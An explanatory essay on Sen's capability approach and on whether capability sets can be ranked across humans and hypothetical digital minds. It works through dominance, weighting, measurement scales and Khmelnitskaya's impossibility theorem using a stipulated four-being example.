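# Comparing capability sets between humans and radically different minds

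## Functionings, capability sets and why they need an index

The capability approach is a way of judging how well off people are by what they can do and be, rather than by what they own or how satisfied they feel. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed it in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, and developed it over the following decade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, the approach has been used most widely in the study of development, where the United Nations Development Programme adopted it as an alternative to measures such as national income per head.

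A capability comparison covers many dimensions, such as health, schooling and company, and people disagree about how much each should count. That makes it hard to say which of two humans is better off overall. Comparing a human with a digital mind, which runs on computer hardware, is harder still, because such a mind would not eat and might be able to copy itself.

### Functionings and capability sets

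Sen calls the things that a person does or is *functionings*. Some are elementary, such as being well nourished or being able to read. Others are elaborate, such as running an election campaign or performing a classical dance (Alkire 2015, *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*). Functionings differ from the goods that help bring them about. Owning a bicycle is not the same as cycling, and a person without legs may be fond of a bicycle but gets no transport from it.

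Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, compares two poor men. One has a higher income and buys and eats more food. But he also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is weaker and more undernourished than the other man. Sen thought it obvious that the richer man does not have the higher standard of living. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The Capability Approach*, use "conversion factors" to mean the personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn resources into a functioning.

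Most people can choose among several ways of living, each of which brings a different combination of functionings, called a *bundle*. A bundle is written as a list of levels, one for each dimension. Suppose a woman could take a job in the city, where she would eat well but know nobody, or stay in her village, where food is short but her friends live nearby. If N is nourishment and A is affiliation (friendship and a part in a community), the city might offer her (N7, A2) and the village (N4, A7). Her *capability set* contains all the bundles open to her, including these two, and she realises one of them.

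Sen argued that the whole set matters, even though a person will live only one of the lives in it. He gave the example of two people who are starving to the same degree. One is very poor and has nothing to eat, while the other is religious and has chosen to fast. Only the one who fasts could have eaten. Sen still held that we should judge someone's standard of living mostly by the life they actually lead, while giving some value to the options they passed over.

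### What has value, and how much

In Sen's account, evaluating anything requires answering at least two questions: which things have value, and how valuable are they? In the capability approach, those things are functionings, which are what people do and are, and capabilities. People do and are countless things, so choosing which ones matter is itself a value judgement. Putting nourishment on the list, for example, gives it some positive weight but doesn't settle how much.

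A list alone is enough for some comparisons. If one bundle has at least as much as another on every dimension, and more on at least one, it is better whatever the exact weights. This relation is called *dominance*. The Pareto principle applies the same reasoning to people's utilities, and it can conflict with dominance in functionings.

One option does not dominate another if it does worse on even one dimension. Sen, for example, compared China and India using figures from the early 1980s. Life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and more than two thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians, so China dominates on those two dimensions. But China had a major famine between 1959 and 1961, and its government did not give citizens access to a range of news sources. If avoiding famine and access to information also count, neither country dominates.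 Sen was content to set the dimensions side by side, since he did not consider it a failure to leave some pairs unranked.

The share of pairs that dominance can rank can fall quickly as dimensions are added. If two bundles have *k* dimensions, and each bundle is equally likely to be ahead on each dimension, independently of the others and with no ties, then the first dominates the second with probability (1/2)^*k*, and the second dominates the first with the same probability. The chance that dominance ranks the pair is therefore 1/2^(*k*−1), which is one in two for two dimensions, one in eight for four, and one in 512 for ten. Dominance ranks more pairs of real lives than this because advantages tend to go together, and someone who is rich is often also healthier and better schooled. Sen accordingly expected dominance to be useful for comparing the very rich with the very poor, but much less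 useful for comparing people whose advantages are mixed.

### Orderings and weights

A ranking is *complete* if, for any two items, either the first is at least as good as the second or the second is at least as good as the first (Collins, *Rationality*). Ranking people by income alone is complete, because for any two people, either one earns more or they earn the same.

A ranking is *transitive* if, whenever it places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C. For example, with L for learning, if a transitive ranking places (N5, L5) above (N4, L5), and (N4, L5) above (N4, L3), then it must place (N5, L5) above (N4, L3).

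A *partial ordering* is transitive but need not be complete. *Preordering* (Blackorby 2018) also requires such a relation to be reflexive, meaning that each item is at least as good as itself. Dominance is a partial ordering that ranks (N6, L3) above (N5, L3) but leaves (N6, L3) and (N4, L6) unranked relative to each other.

Two bundles can be unranked without being equally good. If the first bundle in that last pair improves from (N6, L3) to (N7, L3), dominance still does not rank it against (N4, L6). Had the two bundles been exactly equal in value, the improvement would have put the first one ahead.

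*Weights* are numbers that set how much each dimension counts. The usual method is to multiply each level by its weight and add the results. With equal weights, (N6, L3) scores 9 and (N4, L6) scores 10. With nourishment counted double, they score 15 and 14, so the order reverses even though the facts about the two lives are the same. This is why Alkire treats weights as value judgements made for a particular evaluation, and denies that any functioning has a permanent weight relative to the others.

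An *index* is a rule that turns levels on many dimensions into one overall score or ranking. The most familiar kind is a weighted sum, which ranks every pair of options. Many decisions don't require a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who must choose one of five objects and knows that she prefers A to all the rest. She doesn't need to rank B, C, D and E among themselves.

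### Rawls's index of primary goods

Philosophers and economists had faced the problem a few years before Sen's first lecture, in a debate about goods rather than capabilities. The American philosopher John Rawls held that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle. Applying it requires identifying the least advantaged. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) does this by comparing people's *primary goods*, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want. These are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth, which the book discusses later.

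Wolff (2022) explains in *The Indexing Problem* that Rawls needs an index of primary goods to choose between two arrangements when one provides more opportunity but less wealth than the other. The choice is easy without an index when one arrangement provides at least as much of every primary good and more of at least one.

Rawls tried to limit the weighing that an index of goods requires. In his theory everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, so these don't have to be weighed against money, and the index covers only authority, income and wealth. He also thought that only the worst-off group needs detailed weights. For the other groups it is enough to know that they are better off, which is often clear because they have more of every good that is distributed unequally. To set the weights, Rawls proposed asking which combination of goods it would be rational for a typical member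 of the worst-off group to prefer. He admitted that the answer would rest partly on intuitive estimates.

In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) argued that any list of primary goods with more than one good on it raises an index problem that is in principle as hard as comparing different people's satisfactions, the problem primary goods were meant to avoid. He described a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. Equal income does not make this person equally well off. Rawls could add health to the list, but then he would need a rate of exchange between health and wealth. Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, judged that Rawls had given no adequate directions for building the index, and proposed a version of the difference principle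 that uses a partial ordering of people's prospects instead.

Sen had a different objection to Rawls. He argued that the same goods do more for some people than for others, as the man with the parasite shows, so a theory of equality should look at what people can do with their goods. Arrow's haemophiliac supports this change. But the theory still needs an index, and Sen conceded in his 1979 lecture that combining several capabilities into one measure is a serious problem, much like the one Rawls had with primary goods.

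Anyone who divides resources by capability faces the problem of weighing different functionings against each other. Suppose a charity can help one of two people, whose levels of nourishment (N) and learning (L) are (N6, L3) and (N4, L6). If it wants to help the worse off, it has to decide who that is. If it wants to do the most good, it has to compare a gain in nourishment for one with a gain in learning for the other. It could give them equal sums of money, but conversion factors differ, so this may leave them with very unequal capabilities. The charity avoids the problem only if one person's bundle dominates the other's, or if its purpose covers a single functioning, as a famine relief fund's does.

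### When the minds are not alike

Rawls and Sen both relied on people being alike. Rawls assumed that everyone's physical needs and psychological capacities fall within a normal range, and he compared people by things they all normally need. Sen criticised him for this because people's needs vary with their health, work, climate and body size. Yet Sen's own remedy in 1979 started from whatever broad agreement there is in people's preferences and filled the gaps with a society's established conventions about what matters more. Humans and digital minds share no such conventions.

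A mind is radically different from a human one, as the term is used here, when it shares few dimensions with human beings, has different limits on those it does share, and perhaps values them differently. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe how large these differences might be. Digital minds need not suffer from disease, ageing or bad weather. Given enough hardware, they could quickly make exact copies of themselves, and they might think thousands of times faster than people do. They could have more and deeper friendships than a human being can, and keep them for far longer. Someone could also design them with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's.

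No one has settled whether any digital mind has interests, that is, whether its life can go better or worse for it. Shulman and Bostrom assume that an AI with the right design could be conscious, and they point out that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness. The two digital minds in the example below are likewise assumed to have interests, so the example is not evidence that any existing system has them.

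Ana and Ben are humans, and Dex and Eli are digital minds. The four dimensions are nourishment (N), affiliation (A), learning (L), and control over one's own stored state and copies (M). Higher numbers are better. The numbers are stipulated, and the results are derived from them rather than drawn from the literature.

| | N: nourishment | A: affiliation | L: learning | M: control over stored state and copies |
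|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (human) | 8 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Ben (human) | 5 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Dex (digital) | – | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Eli (digital) | – | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A dash means that the being cannot have a level on that dimension. Dex has no body to nourish, so Dex has a dash for nourishment rather than the low level a starving person would have. Affiliation and learning are *shared dimensions*, on which both kinds of being can have a level, while nourishment and control over copies are *unshared*.

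The comparison within each kind is easy and doesn't require weights. Ana has more nourishment than Ben (8 against 5), more affiliation (6 against 4) and the same learning, so Ana dominates Ben. Dex has more than Eli of everything that either of them can have (7 against 3, 9 against 4 and 6 against 2), so Dex dominates Eli.

Dominance over the whole list can't rank any human against any digital mind, because only the humans have nourishment and only the digital minds have some control over their copies. Counting the dashes as zeros would not help, because each side would still be ahead on one dimension. To rank Ana and Dex, an index would need an exchange rate between nourishment and control over copies, and neither of them has lived with both. Ana could say how much learning she would give up to eat better, and Dex could say how much learning would make up for losing some control over its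 copies. Combining those two rates would give the missing one, but only if a unit of learning is worth the same in both lives.

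## Choosing and measuring dimensions for unlike minds

Ana and Dex share only two dimensions because the example treats nourishment as one dimension and control over copies as another. Broader dimensions would give them more in common. Few kinds of mind can eat, but any mind that lasts has to keep itself going somehow, so "maintaining oneself" could apply to a human, a crab or a program.

### Levels of description

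Even among humans, it isn't obvious what counts as a single functioning. Crocker, in *Functioning and Capability*, separates six that involve food: choosing to eat, eating, enjoying the food, digesting it, being nourished, and the work or play that nourishment makes possible. A person can have some of these without the others. A hospital patient on a feeding tube is nourished without eating, while Sen's man with the parasite eats plenty and stays undernourished. Dex can do none of the first five. But electricity and working hardware make Dex's activities possible much as food makes Ana's possible, so a general enough description of the sixth covers both.

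Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, defended general descriptions in *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987) against relativists, who think that ideas of a good life hold only within the society that produced them. Following Aristotle, she divided the inquiry into two stages. The first identifies a part of life in which everyone has to make choices, such as bodily appetite or the fear of death, and gives a "thin" definition of the matching virtue as whatever it is to choose well there. The second looks for a "thick" definition, which specifies what choosing well consists in. She compared this with thunder. People could talk about "that noise in the clouds" before anyone could explain it, and those who credited Zeus were wrong about the same noise that science later explained.

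A general account can also have many concrete versions. Friends in England and ancient Athens had different customs about visiting, but both could fit an account of friendship that mentions mutual enjoyment, goodwill and some form of shared life. Nussbaum later drew up a list of ten central capabilities on the same principle, including affiliation and play. She leaves countries with different histories some room to specify each entry in their own way, and Kao describes the list as revisable and "realizable in multiple ways". Nussbaum keeps the list general because she wants many societies to be able to accept it. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* she argues that capabilities can support a theory of justice only if someone specifies a definite set of them.

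Nussbaum's critics doubt that general headings describe anything common to all people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the main opposition to thin universal theories like hers comes from communitarians, most notably Michael Walzer. Nussbaum considered the objection that culture shapes every experience, even hunger and the fear of death. She agreed, but replied that people from different cultures still recognise one another's experiences, and that human bodies limit how far those experiences can vary. For example, Africans, Asians and Europeans all use calories and protein in the same way, so their dietary needs can't differ much.

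That reply works for humans because they share a physiology, which Ana and Dex do not. Nussbaum also thought that the life and values of a being that could not die would be too unlike a human's for the two to share one inquiry into the good. A digital mind that can restore itself from a stored copy might therefore fall outside that inquiry.

Abstraction also hides how one thing is weighed against another. To give Ana a level of "maintaining oneself", an evaluator has to combine her food, sleep and warmth. Dex's level would combine power, repairs and control over its stored state. The evaluator must then decide which human level matches which digital one. Suppose someone treats nourishment and control over copies as two forms of a single dimension S and carries the numbers over unchanged. Ben then has (S5, A4, L5) and Dex has (S6, A7, L9), so Dex dominates Ben, although dominance could not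 rank them before. But if Dex's M6 amounted to only 4 units of S, the ranking would disappear again. The evaluator still needs an exchange rate between nourishment and control over copies, but it is now harder to notice. At the extreme, a single dimension called "living well" would cover every mind, but a level on it is what an index is supposed to work out.

### Recording a functioning that a mind cannot have

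Some minds will be unable to achieve some functionings, however broad the headings. The example marks these with a dash, meaning "not applicable". An evaluator could instead give a zero, or give full marks because a being without a need has nothing left to secure.

The case for scoring a missing capability as zero, rather than marking it with a dash, is that a capability evaluation looks at what a being can do and be, whatever the reason it cannot do more. Sen points out that people with physical disabilities may need specific goods to achieve mobility (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If someone cannot walk and has no wheelchair, a low mobility score records the loss and supports a claim to a wheelchair, while a dash would hide both. Nussbaum (2003) counted justice for people with disabilities among the three most urgent problems of justice that social-contract theories, including Rawls's,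 have difficulty with. An index that left out whatever a disabled person cannot do would have the same difficulty.

Scoring Dex zero on nourishment, though, would wrongly suggest deprivation. Dex is not hungry, weak or ill, and food would not help.

The dash avoids this by marking a dimension as having no point for a particular being. In Nussbaum's reading of Aristotle, gods have no use for a concept such as justice because they lack the experiences of limitation that give it its point. Nourishment likewise presupposes a body that food sustains. The difficulty is allowing the dash for Dex but not for a person who cannot walk. One possible test is what members of a species can usually do. Another is whether the being still has the interest that the functioning serves. A person who cannot walk still has an interest in getting around, whereas Dex has no interest that food would serve.

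How well this test works depends on how the dimension is described. In a city with ramps and lifts, a wheelchair user may get about as well as anyone. If the dimension is "walking", she still scores zero. If it is "mobility", she scores high, and her score drops when the lifts break down and she has reason to complain.

Dashes also complicate the arithmetic. A dash contributes nothing to a total, just like a zero, so an evaluator who wants the two to differ might average over the applicable dimensions instead. Dex's average is 22/3, or about 7.3. But a mind that could only learn, at level 9, would average 9 and score higher than Dex, which learns just as much and also has friends.

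Full marks make sense if nourishment matters because it prevents hunger, weakness and disease. Dex cannot suffer any of these, so Dex already has everything nourishment would provide. Nussbaum discusses a similar argument, which she traces to Marx, that some virtues only make up for defects in how people live, and that a better life would contain neither. Marx thought communism would remove the need for bourgeois justice and generosity. Nussbaum replied, again following Aristotle, that removing a problem usually means losing something valuable as well. Without private property, for instance, nobody can be generous with their own belongings. A being that never eats misses flavours and shared meals, so it might deserve full marks for freedom from malnourishment and a different score for the enjoyment of food, which Crocker counts separately.

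Giving full marks wherever a need seems to be absent is the riskiest choice for humans, because people may need things they don't want. Sen worried that people in harsh circumstances stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. A woman who has been housebound for years may no longer wish to go out, but that doesn't mean she can. The same doubt applies to the minds Shulman and Bostrom describe, whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, although in their case a designer rather than hardship removed the wish.

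In the example, the Ana–Dex ranking can depend on how missing functionings are scored. Suppose that a secured dimension counts as 10 and that all dimensions have equal weight. If every missing functioning scores zero, Dex leads Ana by 22 to 19. One could argue that Ana has no need to control copies, since she has none, and give her full marks for M. If Dex also gets full marks for nourishment (N), Dex leads by 32 to 29, but if Dex still gets zero, Ana leads by 29 to 22. An evaluator who is stricter about one kind's missing functionings than the other's can therefore put either one ahead. The scoring also affects whether dominance can rank a human against a digital mind.

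### Profiles of animal consciousness

Researchers who study animal minds face similar choices. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) proposed profiling each species on five dimensions. The profiles describe the kind of experience an animal has, not how well its life is going.

| Dimension | What varies | An example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail an animal consciously perceives with each sense | Elephants probably have a richer sense of smell than humans but less detailed vision |
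| Evaluative richness | How finely its experience registers good and bad | Rats put up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter drink |
| Unity | Whether its experiences at one time belong to a single perspective | Pigeons can transfer some visual learning from one eye to the other, but only for part of the visual field |
| Temporality | Whether its experience forms a continuous stream, and whether it can recall the past and simulate the future | Scrub-jays plan ahead when they store food |
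| Selfhood | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world | Cleaner wrasse, a kind of fish, seem to recognise a mark on their own throat in a mirror, though this result is controversial |

Birch and colleagues reject a single scale of consciousness. Doctors have used such a scale, running from coma to full wakefulness, for patients with brain injuries, but critics object that it leaves out important differences between patients. Differences between species are probably even greater. An elephant may be ahead of a human in smell and behind in vision, so even "perceptual richness" can't be given a single overall level. They conclude that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense".

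They also say that a good dimension should be conceptually distinct from the others, even if it turns out to be correlated with them, and should allow informative comparisons between species. It also needs the right level of detail, since a list that captured every interesting difference would never end. Richness of vision, for example, has at least three components, which are how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can detect, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. If one species leads on all three, it has richer vision overall. If the components vary separately, researchers may do better to compare species on each of them. By the same reasoning, "maintaining oneself" is a useful dimension only if its parts tend to rise and fall together, and nobody knows whether they would across humans and digital minds.

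Birch and colleagues think it is too early to measure all five dimensions numerically, and they present their profiles of elephants, crows and their relatives, and cephalopods such as octopuses as conjectures. They do offer rough comparisons, suggesting for example that experience may be more unified in mammals than in birds, because birds lack the main bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain. Veit (2023) argues that researchers can, at least in principle, measure each of these five dimensions separately.

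Some decisions still seem to need a single number. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wants to compare species so that charities can decide which animals to help. One method is to ask people for trade-offs directly, but the answers vary widely. In one small survey, the median respondent thought one human was as valuable as 500 chickens, and in a larger repeat the figure was 25. The organisation prefers to find measurable signs of morally important features, score each species on them and weight the scores. It expected this to take between 5,000 and 7,000 hours of work. It lists three serious difficulties: finding such signs, comparing them across distantly related species, and combining them into one weighted metric. Birch and colleagues' profiles could help with the first two, but the third requires weights, and what a weight means depends on the scale of the score it multiplies.

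### Scales and units

The comparison of mammals with birds ranks one above the other but doesn't measure the distance between them. It uses an *ordinal* scale, on which only the order of the numbers has meaning. Any transformation that preserves the order is allowed, so levels of 1, 2 and 3 carry the same information as 1, 2 and 50.

On an *interval* scale, differences have meaning too, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 68, which have a different ratio. The allowed transformations replace each level *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive.

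A *ratio* scale has a meaningful zero, so only the unit is arbitrary, and the allowed transformations replace *u* with *au*. Mass is measured on a ratio scale, so a 10-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram bag whether we weigh them in kilograms or pounds.

The dimensions of a single concept may have different types of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest that this could be true of human welfare if pleasure has a ratio scale, preference satisfaction an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal scale. In the example, nourishment might have a ratio scale and affiliation only an ordinal one.

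With equal weights, Dex leads Ana by 22 (7 + 9 + 6) to 19 (8 + 6 + 5). If we measure nourishment in units half the size, every N number doubles. Ana's N8 becomes N16, and she leads by 27 to 22, although she is no better nourished than before. Halving the weight on nourishment would restore the original result, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. If learning has only an ordinal scale, an evaluator could also replace Dex's L9 with L5.5, because Dex would still rank above Ana and Ben (both at 5) and Eli (at 4). Ana would then lead by 19 to 18.5.

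Multiplying levels instead of adding them solves the problem of units for beings that share all their dimensions. Ana's levels multiply to 240 and Ben's to 100. Doubling the nourishment numbers gives 480 and 200, so Ana stays ahead, as she would with any other unit. Multiplying doesn't solve the problem for Ana and Dex, because changing the unit of nourishment affects only Ana's product. Dex's levels multiply to 378, which is more than Ana's original 240 but less than her 480 after doubling.

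### Khmelnitskaya's theorem

The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya showed that the trouble extends beyond sums and products. She was studying how to rank social arrangements when the welfare of different groups is measured on different scales. Weymark and Khmelnitskaya (2000) proved a first version of the result for ordinal and interval scales in *Social choice with independent subgroup utility scales*, and Khmelnitskaya extended it to other scales, including ratio scales, in *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales*. Hedden and Nebel apply the result to the dimensions of a single concept by substituting dimensions for people.

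There are at least three options to rank, and the dimensions fall into two or more groups. Each group has an ordinal, interval or ratio scale. Within a group it may be possible to compare a level on one dimension with a level on another, but between groups it is not. A rule takes the levels of all the options and returns a complete and transitive ranking. The theorem concerns seven conditions on such a rule:

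- *Unrestricted Domain*: the rule returns a ranking whatever levels the options have.
- *Pareto Indifference*: two options with the same level on every dimension are equally good.
- *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*: the ranking of two options depends only on their own levels, so a change in a third option makes no difference to it.
- *Weak Pareto*: an option with a higher level on every dimension is better.
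- *Continuity*: if one option is better than another, it remains better after small enough changes in the levels of either.
- *Informational Invariance across Subgroups*: the ranking stays the same when the numbers for each group undergo any transformation that the group's scale allows, independently of the other groups.
- *Weak Subgroup Nondictatorship*: no single group of dimensions fixes the whole ranking by itself.

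No rule can meet all seven conditions. Any rule that meets the first six ranks the options by one group of dimensions and doesn't use the others even to break ties. If levels of different dimensions within that group aren't comparable either, a single dimension determines the ranking. The result holds even when every group has a ratio scale, as long as the groups' units are independent.

The simplest case has two dimensions, N and M, each with a ratio scale and its own unit. If levels can be negative, for conditions that are bad in themselves, a bundle can be good on N and bad on M, such as (1, −2), with N listed first. Changing the units can turn (1, −2) into any other bundle with a positive N and a negative M, but it leaves (0, 0) unchanged. Informational Invariance therefore requires all those bundles to compare with (0, 0) in the same way.

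The mixed bundles can't all be exactly as good as (0, 0), because (2, −1) is better than (1, −2) on both dimensions. Suppose they are all better. Then (0.001, −1000) is better than (0, 0), and so is (N, −1000) for any smaller positive N. By Continuity, (0, −1000) cannot be worse than (0, 0). It cannot be better either, because by Weak Pareto, (N, −1000) is worse than (0, 0) for every negative N, however close to zero. So (0, −1000) is exactly as good as (0, 0), and a loss of 1,000 on M makes no difference. If the mixed bundles are all worse than (0, 0), the same steps show that N makes no difference. A longer proof extends this to every pair of bundles and to the other scales.

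### Ways out of the theorem

Hedden and Nebel find the result impossible to believe, because a dimension that never affects the ranking is hardly a dimension of the concept. They therefore look for a condition to give up.

One possibility is to let some pairs go unranked. Dominance then meets all the remaining conditions. Hedden and Nebel set this aside because they are inclined to think that a comparative such as "better" ranks every pair. Sen did not think so, and the theorem is much less of a threat to anyone who agrees with him. Hedden and Nebel are also doubtful about a rule that only picks out the best option, since it does not rank the other options. Another proposal is to drop Weak Pareto because some things are good only up to a point, but they would rather redefine such a dimension as closeness to the ideal amount. They also do not want to compare levels across groups directly,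 because they think it makes no sense to ask whether a person's knowledge is greater than her pleasure.

Dropping Continuity allows some dimensions to take absolute priority over others. An index could rank beings by learning and use nourishment only to break ties, but then the smallest loss of learning would outweigh any gain in nourishment. Other rules avoid a fixed order of priority, but Hedden and Nebel show that they have extreme consequences too. In the case of N and M above, the mixed bundles would still all rank above (0, 0) or all rank below it, however large the good or the bad.

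Another approach is to question whether only a bundle's levels matter, as the first three conditions together imply. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that other facts can change the weights. For instance, equality might count for more when someone falls below a minimum level of welfare. Hedden and Nebel answer that falling below the minimum should then be a further dimension. Similarly, they say that if simplicity counts for more in physics than in ecology, some deeper theoretical virtue should explain why. The question is harder for unlike minds, because affiliation might plausibly matter more in a human life than in a digital one simply because of what each being is. On Hedden and Nebel's view, one should look for a further dimension that explains the difference, but they give no reason to expect that there always is one.

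They do reject Informational Invariance. Morreau and Weymark had pointed out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (2016) that the standard framework cannot distinguish a real change in someone's wellbeing from a change of measurement scale. Suppose two people measure the length, width and height of some boxes, and one writes down numbers twice as large as the other's. They may disagree about the size of the boxes, or one may be using inches and the other half inches. Informational Invariance treats a change of units and a real change in the boxes alike, but an index should ignore only the change of units and need not ignore the real change.

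Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the amounts they stand for, such as 5 kilograms instead of 5. Suppose one unit of N stands for 300 kilocalories absorbed each day and counts as much as one unit of learning. Ana's N8 is then 2,400 kilocalories. In units of 150 kilocalories her level is 16, but each unit counts half as much, so her total is still 19. Only a change in how well she is nourished can alter it. Without Informational Invariance, many rules satisfy the other six conditions. One is to pick a reference amount on each dimension, express every level relative to it, and add the results.

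Someone could still defend a version of the rejected condition for real amounts by arguing, for example, that if nobody could detect a proportional change in all the amounts on a dimension, nobody could know a ranking that depended on such changes. Hedden and Nebel reply that this argument is far more contentious than the idea that pounds and kilograms should give the same answer. They respond to the worry that their solution permits too many rules by saying that concepts differ and may need different ones. They do not recommend any particular rule.

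Ana and Dex can therefore be compared in principle, but there is no method for doing so. Among humans, an evaluator could choose reference amounts from facts that hold for nearly everyone, such as the diet that keeps an adult healthy. No such fact connects nourishment with control over copies. The theorem allows an evaluator to count 300 kilocalories a day as much as one unit of M, but nothing in human or digital life makes that rate more reasonable than one twice as high.

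Even the dimensions that both minds share may be hard to compare. Hedden and Nebel's framework assumes that two options with the same degree on a dimension have equally much of it. This is plausible for two humans' nourishment, but much less so for Ana's and Dex's affiliation. If Dex kept up a thousand friendships at once and thought a thousand times faster than Ana, its level of affiliation would depend on whether one counted friends, hours together or how well the friends knew each other. The example stipulates a level of 7 for Dex and 6 for Ana. To compare real minds, we would first need a measure of affiliation that means the same thing in both lives.

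## Dominance comparisons that use no weights

Dominance uses only the order of the levels on each dimension, so it needs neither a common unit nor an exchange rate between dimensions. Changing the unit of nourishment can reverse the order of Ana and Dex in a weighted sum, but Ana has more nourishment than Ben in any unit. An evaluator still has to determine that Dex's affiliation is higher than Ana's, but not by how much.

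### What dominance requires

To use Sen's "dominance partial ordering", people need to agree only on which things are valuable, not on how much each counts. Two evaluators who disagree about whether learning matters more than friendship must still both rank Ana above Ben.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) proved in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that a weighted-sum ranking of two bundles holds under every choice of weights if and only if the higher-ranked bundle dominates the other, meaning it is at least as high on every dimension. If it is lower on even one dimension, an evaluator can reverse the ranking by putting nearly all the weight there.

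Dominance also works when the scales are only ordinal. *From Composite Indicators to Partial Orders* (Fattore, Maggino and Colombo, 2012) gives an example with three signs of poverty: whether a household struggles to make ends meet, how often it receives gifts of food, and how often it receives gifts of money, with both frequencies ranging from "never" to "often". A household that struggles and often receives both is more deprived than one that copes and receives neither. Nobody has to decide whether the step from "never" to "seldom" is as large as the step from "sometimes" to "often".

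Sen thought the method useful for comparing the very rich with the very poor, and for judging periods in which a society improves or declines in every respect. His evidence from India also mostly showed women doing worse than men. Women and girls died at higher rates than men and boys at most ages, were ill more often and used medical services less. He could conclude from these figures that there was bias against women without building an index of it.

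His comparison of China and India had no such result, because people in China lived longer and more of them could read, but the country had suffered a famine and its citizens had poorer access to news. An index such as gross national product (GNP) per head would rank the two countries, but Sen showed that the ranking might be worth little, and asked why anyone should give up being "vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong". According to the World Bank, China's GNP per head grew by 5.0 per cent a year between 1960 and 1982 and India's by 1.3 per cent, and China was 19 per cent ahead in 1982. These figures imply that India was 54 per cent ahead in 1960, yet the economist Simon Kuznets had estimated that China was about 20 per cent ahead in 1958.

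### Zeros and full marks for missing functionings

To apply dominance to all four dimensions, an evaluator has to replace the dashes with numbers. If each dash becomes a zero, Ana has (N8, A6, L5, M0), Dex has (N0, A7, L9, M6) and Eli has (N0, A3, L4, M2). Dex is ahead of Ana on three dimensions but behind on nourishment, and Ana is ahead of Eli on three but behind on control over copies, so both pairs are unranked.

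Likewise, neither of two minds dominates the other if each has a positive level on a dimension the other lacks. Suppose X has a positive level on dimension *i*, where Y scores zero, and Y has a positive level on dimension *j*, where X scores zero. X is ahead on *i*, so Y does not dominate X. Y is ahead on *j*, so X does not dominate Y. Their levels on other dimensions make no difference. Even if Ana had a thousand times Eli's affiliation and learning, Eli's M2 would keep the pair unranked.

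A ranking becomes possible if one of them has nothing on its own dimension. If Eli lost all control over its copies, its bundle would be (N0, A3, L4, M0), and both Ana and Ben would dominate it. But a level of M0.001 would make Eli unranked against them again, because under dominance the smallest advantage blocks a ranking just as the largest does.

Giving full marks also produces a deadlock, but with the leads reversed. If a fully secured functioning counts as 10, Ana has (N8, A6, L5, M10), Dex has (N10, A7, L9, M6) and Eli has (N10, A3, L4, M2). Each digital mind is now ahead of Ana on nourishment, and Ana is ahead of each on control over copies. The general proof needs only one change. If X is below 10 on *i* and Y is below 10 on *j*, then Y is ahead on *i* and X is ahead on *j*, because each gets full marks where it needs nothing. A ranking is therefore possible only if X reaches 10 on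 *i* or Y reaches 10 on *j*. If Ana were at N10, she would dominate Eli but still not Dex.

Other ways of filling the gaps do produce rankings. The table gives the dominant member of each pair.

| Score for a missing functioning | Ana and Dex | Ana and Eli | Ben and Dex | Ben and Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | unranked | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| 10 for everyone | unranked | unranked | unranked | unranked |
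| 10 for humans, 0 for digital minds | unranked | Ana | unranked | Ben |
| 0 for humans, 10 for digital minds | Dex | unranked | Dex | unranked |
| 5 for everyone | unranked | Ana | Dex | Ben |

Giving full marks to one kind and zeros to the other puts the favoured kind ahead on both unshared dimensions, so only members of that kind come out on top. A score of 5 for everyone looks fairer and ranks three of the four pairs, but it implies that having no need for food is exactly as good as being nourished at level 5, which is Ben's level. That is a judgement about how much nourishment is worth to beings of different kinds, and an evaluator who could defend it would already have done more than agree on a list.

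### Comparing only the shared dimensions

An evaluator could instead drop nourishment and control over copies, and compare everyone on affiliation and learning. Dex then has (A7, L9), Ana (A6, L5), Ben (A4, L5) and Eli (A3, L4). Dex dominates Ana, Ana dominates Ben, and Ben dominates Eli. This ranks all four without weights or invented scores.

The ranking is complete because it leaves out facts that could have made some pairs incomparable. If a famine cut Ana's nourishment from 8 to 1 but didn't affect her friendships or learning, she would still rank above Ben, whose nourishment is 5, and above Eli. Dex would stay at the top even if its operator could delete or rewrite it at will. Dropping a dimension can never reverse a dominance ranking, but it can create one if that dimension was the only thing preventing it.

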